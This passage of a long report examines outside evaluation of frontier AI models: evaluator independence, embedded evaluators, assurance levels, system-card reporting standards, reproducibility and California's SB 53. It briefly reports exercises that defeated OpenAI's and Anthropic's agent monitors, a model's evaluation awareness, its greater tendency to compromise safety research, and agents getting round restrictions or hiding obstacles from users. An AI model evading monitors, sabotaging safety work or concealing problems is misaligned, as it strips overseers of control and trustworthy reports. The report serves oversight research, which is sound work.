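METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Updates* lists donor commitments of about $71 million over the six months to August 2026. But the companies give METR free use of their models, and METR can't use donations to buy access to unreleased ones. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

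METR also has personal connections to the companies. It works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people directly involved in one of its evaluations have close relationships with company employees. METR says it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such overlap is hard to avoid because experts in the same field have usually met.

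The developer's power to choose its evaluator may matter more than these friendships. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A developer could refuse the next request for access from an evaluator known for harsh reports, and no one outside would hear about it. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry.

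### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said both companies were seeking strict editorial control over publications as late as 5 October.

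The companies feared that evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded in one company from working at another at the same time. The fear has some basis. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But observers could discourage staff from speaking openly, and a ban on working at two companies at once would strain a field with only a few dozen organisations.

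Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions and chose what to publish. Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

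On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
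| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier at the time. It can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. SecureBio was in the first tier, reviewing the part of the August Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. Anthropic was also holding early talks with Hugging Face.

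Anthropic can't veto METR's findings under this arrangement. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it has defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than those of the research assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public. But they might not have saved much of the missing evidence, depending on how narrow the categories turn out to be. METR's estimate relied heavily on information about computing power and training, which Anthropic regards as commercially sensitive, according to Infobae.

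Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access better than its authority, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank can't choose its supervisor or end the supervision.

Anthropic announced its first embedded partnership in September, with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Accenture also helps Anthropic promote its products to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict. Accenture could still be an honest evaluator, but a critical report might harm its own sales. By mid-October the partnership was still at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR had.

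OpenAI has also let outsiders test some of its internal controls. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. METR had carried out a similar exercise at Anthropic in March and also found new vulnerabilities. These exercises check whether the developer would notice if the model misbehaved, which a test of the model can't do.

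### Four levels of assurance

Outside testing of a model can mean four days with an API or months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They define an audit as a check of a developer's safety claims and practices that uses confidential information. Each higher level requires the auditor to take less on trust.

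| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Uses more confidential information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
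| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the company's systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By these descriptions, the Opus 5.5 test belongs at AAL-1 or below, because METR tested one model through an interface Anthropic provided and had no view of the company's wider practices. The research assessment is harder to place because its access resembles AAL-2, but it addressed a single question, and an audit at that level should cover the company's risks as a whole. The embedded team could come closer to AAL-2 if its work extends to security, internal use of models and how Anthropic makes safety decisions.

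None of these engagements comes near AAL-4, the top level, at which readers would not have to rely on the company's honesty. METR can ask for more data and compare what different people tell it, but a company that wanted to deceive it could withhold an inconvenient result. There is no evidence that Anthropic did so.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and want the findings to expire when those conditions change. Under this rule, AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 would have expired as soon as OpenAI altered the safeguards. Some of METR's findings on Mythos 5.2 would also have expired, because they came from an earlier version than the one Anthropic released.

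The proposal has wide support among specialists, with contributors from 28 affiliations, though most do not necessarily endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, but the levels are no less useful as a description.

### What companies do with the findings

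An outside test improves safety only if someone acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, examines the public record of such action. For the paper, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

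They then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the developer had documented it publicly and credited the finding.

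The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% figure may include warnings that companies acted on, because a developer that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Some findings may also have needed no new measure because existing safeguards already covered them. The study starts from published reports, so it probably misses problems that evaluators raised privately before release and the developer fixed before anyone wrote about them. Casper also contributed to both *Frontier AI Auditing* and the paper by Charnock and colleagues, which argue for stronger outside scrutiny. Criteria fixed in advance limit how far that view could influence the count.

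If companies had quietly acted on half of the 154, the public couldn't tell which half. The record doesn't show an evaluator whether a dangerous flaw they reported still needs attention, or a customer whether the product is safer. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the remedies and follow up on them. The 25 documented responses would need verification too, because the study counts the responses companies announced and doesn't measure whether they worked.

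## How completely system cards report their evaluations

Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, cites the change as an example of how much the method of reporting matters. Repeated attempts can easily produce a jump of that size. A model with a 15% chance of success on every task would have about a 73% chance (1 − 0.85⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. Readers can't interpret either score without knowing how many attempts the model had.

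Researchers have therefore proposed standards for what a system card should contain, and have begun to check real cards against them.

### What a complete report would contain

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society.

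| Category | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would establish or rule out a dangerous ability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, the origin of the grading criteria, and how closely graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the methods used to get the model's best performance |
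| Performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people scored, who they were and how the testers recruited them, or another comparison if human scores are not feasible |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it, results that would have overturned it, predictions for future models, time allowed for analysis before release, and disagreements |

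Normally no more than 23 of the criteria apply to one test, because some are alternatives. For example, a developer describes either its human graders or its automated grader.

The request that developers state which results would have overturned their conclusion matters most for threshold decisions. As thezvi complained, Anthropic did not make clear which results would have done so in the biology exercise with Mythos 5.2.

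The first version of the STREAM checklist doesn't cover red teaming and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found that developers gave too little information about their other evaluations for readers to interpret the results. The checklist therefore doesn't yet cover the tests that most need it, including the exercises with experts that Anthropic uses to assess CB-2.

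Other details concern the circumstances of a test. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, recommend reporting six features of any evaluation:

- who the evaluators were, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what changes would make the findings out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- how the developer chose them and who paid them
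- who reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections

They also want evaluators to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. These details can change what a result means. For example, a report that testers found no universal jailbreak is much more reassuring if they searched for a month than if they searched for an afternoon.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to help people compare results that different organisations publish in different formats. The software collects published results and links each score to the exact test and scoring rule behind it. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500. It also shows whether an outsider has the settings needed to rerun the test, how complete the documentation is,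 who reported the result and whether other reports of it are comparable. The software draws on existing databases, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form, but it can display only what someone has already recorded.

Anthropic's recommendations, published on 13 November 2026, cover the design and running of tests as well as the reporting. They apply to safety evaluations, which Anthropic defines narrowly as measuring a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, whether its response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. Ryan reports that the company wants measurement specialists to work with subject experts, who know which risks are realistic and what a good answer looks like. Anthropic gives priority to defining what to measure before testing begins, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. It also recommends documenting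 the test configuration so that others can reproduce the results.

STREAM closely matches most of this advice. A leading developer and outside researchers therefore largely agree, at least in their written guidance, on what a good report should contain.

### What developers have reported

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the developer had satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then discussed the judgements and settled most disagreements by consensus. They also sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment.

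OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic satisfied at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

The developers did better collectively than individually. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one developer partly satisfied the criterion on some test, and for eight, at least one fully satisfied it. For example, Google gave labelled confidence intervals on a virology test but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each company could therefore have improved its report a good deal by copying the others.

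None of the three companies satisfied the remaining seven criteria. No company gave a sample question, fully described how it had elicited the model's abilities, or stated concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusion.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its ability was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead of them on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

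Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Its report included no sample questions, so readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan. The small number of questions also makes the score imprecise. A score of 50% would have a standard error of nearly nine percentage points.

These comparisons have limits. All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they assessed reports that appeared before the standard existed. They also chose companies that were already among the most open about such tests, so the average developer in 2025 probably reported less.

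Staufer and colleagues looked at a broader sample of 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, written by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive information.

| Feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
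| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports contained any information about how the developer had chosen or paid the evaluators. Outside evaluators did no better than developers, and all the reports by METR, AISI and Apollo Research scored zero on this item. The sample ends in February 2025, and METR has since said more about its funding and its ties to AI companies.

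A more recent assessment comes from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concludes that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'. However, Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data that it used to report.

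This may be part of a wider trend. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40 out of 100, and that leading developers' scores had fallen by nine points in a year. No major developer adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

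### One score, item by item

OpenAI's o3 report says the model scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find the problem in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model, o1, also scored 59%. The table uses Reed and colleagues' findings to show what an outsider could do with the result.

| Item | What OpenAI provided | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Multiple choice with one correct answer | Use the same format |
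| Questions | A score from an early version of the test | Run the final version, which has slightly different questions |
| Sample question | None | Look for one in SecureBio's description of the test |
| Elicitation | An incomplete description | Guess the missing details |
| Uncertainty | No labelled confidence interval | Estimate one from the number of questions |
| Human comparison | Expert scores | Compare them, after checking that the experts used the same format |
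| Evidence that would change the conclusion | Nothing concrete | Judge the result without knowing OpenAI's standard |

An outsider could run a similar test but could not be sure it was the same as the developer's. If the two scores differed, the cause might be the questions, the prompts or chance.

The answer format greatly affected the results. SecureBio recommends a version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On a question with five options, a random guess has a 20% chance of matching a single correct answer, but only about a 3% chance of matching the exact set, because there are 31 ways to choose one or more options. When SecureBio ran this version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been saturated, which would explain why it showed no difference between the two models.

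Sampling error could also have hidden part of the improvement. If the test had 300 questions and the two scores were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would extend about eight points in either direction. Two scores of 59% would then be compatible with almost all of the nine-point gain that SecureBio found later. With a confidence interval, readers could have seen that the tie was not proof that o3 was no better than o1.

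OpenAI deserves only limited blame for the choice of format, because SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report. OpenAI clearly explained its change to another benchmark, ProtocolQA, where it replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. A similar explanation for the virology test would have been useful.

SecureBio could run the comparison because it had designed the test and could use both models. When a developer reports a private test on a helpful-only version of a model, outsiders usually have access to neither the test nor that version. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases even a detailed card may not be enough for replication.

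Anthropic reported a figure of 43% for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2. According to cheema, this is the share of transcripts that a judge model scored 6 or higher on a scale from 1 to 10. The figure excludes scores from 2 to 5, which can mean either that the evidence of awareness was weak or that the readings showed awareness but did not link it to any choice.

The share of transcripts with any awareness could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 100%. Outsiders can't narrow that range by rerunning the analysis, because it requires access to the model's internals. Anthropic could narrow it by publishing how many transcripts received each score.

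### Missing settings and unrepeatable results

Reuel and colleagues used their software to measure how often results lack the basic settings needed to rerun a test. Their collection contains about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings.

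Even very basic settings were usually missing. The maximum length of the model's output was missing in 95.6% of cases, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, in 93.9%. For agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were missing in every case.

Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. The collection had reports from both the developer and an outsider for 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark. On average, the developers' reports included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' reports included 16.6% of them.

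The figures describe public reporting in general, since the collection includes leaderboards and community contributions as well as developers' own results. A setting may also appear in a system card but be missing from the database because nobody copied it, so the zero for developers may partly reflect how the researchers gathered the data. But a setting reported in a system card is of little use to people who see the score republished without it.

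The missing settings matter because they can change a result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares setups with more and fewer computing resources, and reports that infrastructure configuration alone can move coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models. The 0.7-point gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, for instance, is small enough to come entirely from such differences.

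Independent repetition would reveal many of these problems, but it is rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations had results from only one party. Of 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same measure, 94 (51.9%) contained scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

Some of those differences are probably due to chance, because the researchers applied the same threshold to tests of all sizes. In an extreme case, where a model has an independent 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs would differ by more than five points over 40% of the time. So although the 51.9% shows that readers can't assume a second organisation would get the same score, it isn't the share of results that are wrong.

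Simula found the same problem in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results because they depended on Anthropic's internal test software, proprietary methods, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers could not use. Similar practices were common at other companies. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outsider who got a lower score than Anthropic might therefore have blamed the test when the safeguard was the cause.

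Outsiders can lose all access to a model. By the time Simula published its analysis, Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide, so nobody outside the company could have repeated even a perfectly documented test. Simula attributes the shutdown to an American export-control order.

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties when they design a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Anthropic had the model search a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents that people had checked. Because the collection doesn't change as the live web does, someone can repeat the search later under the same conditions.

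### Reasons for withholding details

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers also withhold test questions so that they don't end up in models' training data.

A collection of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is useful to evaluators, but attackers can also use it to misuse the model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the report, show them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. A developer that does this can still satisfy the STREAM criterion.

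METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report shows how an outside reviewer can use a developer's private evidence. METR received existing internal documents, including a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, as well as written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark every place where private evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers could see where they were relying on METR's judgement.

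Leaked questions are an easier problem to solve. Reed and colleagues point out that readers would learn a lot about a private test from a single published example, which would reveal very little of the test. If the example is dangerous, the developer can black out the sensitive words, as OpenAI has done.

Trade secrets explain few of the gaps that these studies found. Competitors and terrorists would learn almost nothing from the number of questions in a test, the number of runs or the width of a confidence interval. Elicitation methods are harder to disclose safely, because a full description of the prompts and tools that brought out a dangerous ability could help someone repeat it.

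Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a similar objection to Anthropic's claims about the cyber abilities of a model it had not released publicly. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she notes that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates. A tool that finds 100 genuine flaws may create more work than it saves if it also reports 9,900 false ones. Anthropic could publish this rate without showing anyone how to attack a system. Khlaaf also argues that keeping the model private makes it harder for experts to validate the claims. Another specialist, Ajder, thought the claims appeared substantial.

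Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the strength of a safety claim should depend on who has been able to check the evidence. They propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

| Level | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough material to rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
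| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary and reasons for the redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | No outside reviewer, though the public gets the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background information only |

Under the restricted level, a developer could describe a secret test related to weapons but could not use it as evidence that a model was below a danger threshold or safe to release. Researchers would also list every safety claim in the paper, with its scope and the material needed to evaluate it.

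The proposal responds to what Vishwarupe and colleagues call an "evidential inversion". In most machine-learning research, they argue, scientists expect more openness when a claim has larger consequences, but in frontier safety such claims often come with less. Researchers can rerun a standard image-recognition test from public code and data, but when a developer says that outside red teamers found that its model gives no significant help with weapons, it almost never publishes the test procedure or the reasons for the threshold.

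System cards will inevitably leave out some details of the most consequential tests, because these tests often concern the most dangerous knowledge. That is a good reason for controlled review, but it doesn't justify strong claims based on evidence that nobody outside the company has seen. Governments already have specialists who can examine secret material, so very few tests should need to be withheld from all outside reviewers.

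A larger difficulty is that a conference can enforce its rules only on people who want to publish there, and a developer can put the same claim in a system card on its own website. The proposal would affect system cards only if regulators, customers or the developers themselves adopted it. Controlled review would also need qualified people with time to do it, and outside evaluators already complain of short deadlines.

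### When a complete report describes a weak test

A developer could satisfy every reporting criterion and still have poor evidence. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test or the conclusions. Staufer and colleagues also scored the quality of reporting, so a report that admitted and justified having no review process would have received full marks for that feature.

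*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends two questions that its author, a biologist who writes about AI, learned to ask of scientific papers: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does the measurement support? In her example, researchers claim that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. The measurement may be accurate and perfectly described, but the cells could be breaking the protein down faster, so the result alone doesn't establish the claim.

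The virology test has a similar weakness. It shows only how well o3 answered written questions, which the Cambridge trial suggests is a poor predictor of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. This would be true even if OpenAI had supplied everything missing from the table and SecureBio had reproduced the score exactly.

In another example from Anthropic's recommendations, a developer might measure how often a model refuses to discuss suicide, and publish the prompts, the grading rules and a narrow confidence interval. A model that refused every such request would score very well, but it would leave people without the support or directions to human help they needed. According to Ryan, Anthropic regards declining to engage with someone in crisis as a failure. A model may also respond well to the first message and give harmful help by the fifth, which a test with single messages would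 not detect, however completely it was reported.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that fixed tests are good for checking whether a known problem has returned but much less useful for finding a new one. The company often creates these tests after it has identified a particular kind of failure, such as an agent getting round a restriction or hiding an obstacle from the user. Reporting more detail about the prompts or graders would not make the tests better at finding new problems. OpenAI also can't test a model in every situation it might meet, so it has to judge how well results from limited settings apply elsewhere.

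The details in a card can also be wrong. The first version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card said the model had trained only on the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The training material actually came from a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test questions. Anthropic corrected the statement and replaced a chart of scores on the public test questions with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used for training. McCaslin and colleagues mention a much worse case, Volkswagen's deliberate manipulation of its diesel emissions tests. A reporting standard offers little protection against fabricated results unless someone independent can check them.

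Omissions can also be hard to interpret. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. A later card might therefore omit a score because the company considered the test unsafe to run, rather than because the result was embarrassing. Readers can tell the difference only if the developer explains why it dropped the test.

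Readers can miss a published result if the summary gives a different impression. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. It also reported that the model and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, and that the model handled self-harm worse than before. Simula's researchers argue that Anthropic placed these results beneath a reassuring headline, and call this the clearest sign that the company had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A checklist would count Anthropic's unfavourable figures as reported, but many people would have read only the summary.

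## Which models get a card, when it appears and what the law requires

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card for it about three weeks later. The company had called the March version experimental, although paying subscribers could already use it. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Both companies had made voluntary promises about safety reporting, but no American law set a deadline.

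Since January 2026, California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) has required developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Calling a model "experimental" therefore wouldn't by itself excuse a late report. A company selling the model to ordinary subscribers would find it hard to argue that these first users were helping to evaluate it.

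SB 53 also defines "frontier" rather than leaving the definition to the company. A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning. Developers may learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, and the law would not cover those. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition.

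### Stronger variants of the same model

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together on 5 March 2026, but its system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Pro costs much more and takes much longer to answer. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026), a forum post from that month, compared GPT-5.4 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on five benchmarks. GPT-5.4 Pro scored highest on four, though it led by only 0.1 points on one of them. Mahajan and the co-author could find no public safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro.

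They had noticed the gap by accident. They meant to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Thinking, but spent $6,000 running it on the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro, which did noticeably better. When they looked for OpenAI's own results to compare with theirs, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no card either.

Mahajan and the co-author later added a prominent correction saying that OpenAI had handled Pro versions this way since at least o3-pro in 2025, and that other people had already complained about it. Pro was also probably the Thinking model with extra software that produces several lines of reasoning and picks the best, rather than a separate model. According to a commenter on the post, OpenAI seems to think that if the underlying model is safe to release, then anything that only adds such software is safe too. thezvi likewise writes that GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5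 with far more computing power, and that OpenAI tests it separately only where it thinks the difference matters.

OpenAI's argument is sound for some risks. A model's weights don't change when it gets more time to think, and if the original tests allowed for an attacker who makes many attempts, they may already cover what Pro can do. But they often may not. Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of independent attempts. If Pro makes eight attempts, and picks a correct answer 80% of the time when there is one, its success rate is:

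*(1 − 0.7⁸) × 0.8 ≈ 75%*

A card that reported only the 30% would badly understate what a Pro customer could do. OpenAI recognised this in the GPT-5 system card, which Mahajan and the co-author quote. The company explained that it had tested the Pro version on biology because extra computing power could raise some scores and the standard model was already near the High threshold.

The case for testing Pro separately is therefore strongest when the standard model is just below a threshold. OpenAI reported some Pro results for GPT-5.5, and Pro was well ahead in many of the capability comparisons. thezvi complains that OpenAI left GPT-5.4 Pro out of these comparisons, so readers can't tell how much the strongest available system had improved.

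SB 53 probably doesn't close this gap. It counts the computing power used in training, whereas Pro uses its extra computing power when it answers. A company could reasonably claim that the same weights with different software are neither a new frontier model nor a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Mahajan and a co-author suggest that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation run a standard set of safety tests on every major release that lacks a substantial card. This would be quick, but the public would already have access to the model.

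### Models that the public cannot use

A developer's staff may use a model for months before its release, and some models are never released. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and METR based its estimate of Anthropic's pace partly on three unreleased Anthropic models. System cards follow releases, so a company's most capable model may have no card while staff are using it to help build its successor.

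California has separate rules for internal use. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send summaries of any assessments of that risk to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the office in writing. Companies can submit these summaries confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the public can't obtain them under the state's records law.

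This gives the state some warning about models that nobody outside the company can test. But the company only has to summarise "any assessment", so the state learns only about what the company chose to examine. Anthropic's public risk reports include some of the same information, but a model that it finishes training just after one report may not be covered until the next.

### Changes after publication

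Developers correct cards in different ways. OpenAI revises a web page, while Anthropic reissues a document with a dated list of changes at the front. Apart from the corrected test scores, the list for Opus 4.6 includes one change to a promise, which few readers would otherwise have noticed. The original card, published on 5 February 2026, said that Anthropic had committed to write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. On 10 February, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", which covers fewer models, and explained that it had misquoted the original commitment.

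Anthropic published the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 five days after the model's release. Early users therefore had the company's conclusion about sabotage before they could read the full argument for it.

A change to the model or its safeguards is a bigger problem than a misprint in the card, because the card may then describe a system that is no longer in use. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version of a model, but it doesn't define "substantially". Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A series of small updates, none substantial on its own, could leave customers with a model quite different from the one in the card.

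### What SB 53 requires

The full duties apply to companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The table lists what these large developers must produce.

| What the developer provides | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Review at least yearly, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days |
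| Transparency report | Public | Before or at deployment |
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include basic facts in the transparency report, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement.

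These requirements for a card's contents are light. A developer does not have to give the number of questions in a test, the number of attempts, a confidence interval or a sample question, so most of the omissions that Reed and colleagues found in the spring 2025 reports would probably still be legal. Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

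SB 53 is stricter about truthfulness. Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The law requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds, assess models and use third parties, and then to do what they have described. This makes previously voluntary frameworks binding, but the law sets no minimum standard for the tests, and a company with a vague framework has less to comply with than one with a precise framework. A company can also change its framework if it publishes its reasons.

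Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million each time. That is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company subject to it. A public lawsuit over a false safety claim might well cost a company more than the fine, especially if it was about to sell shares. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they report violations or serious dangers.

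### Who checks compliance

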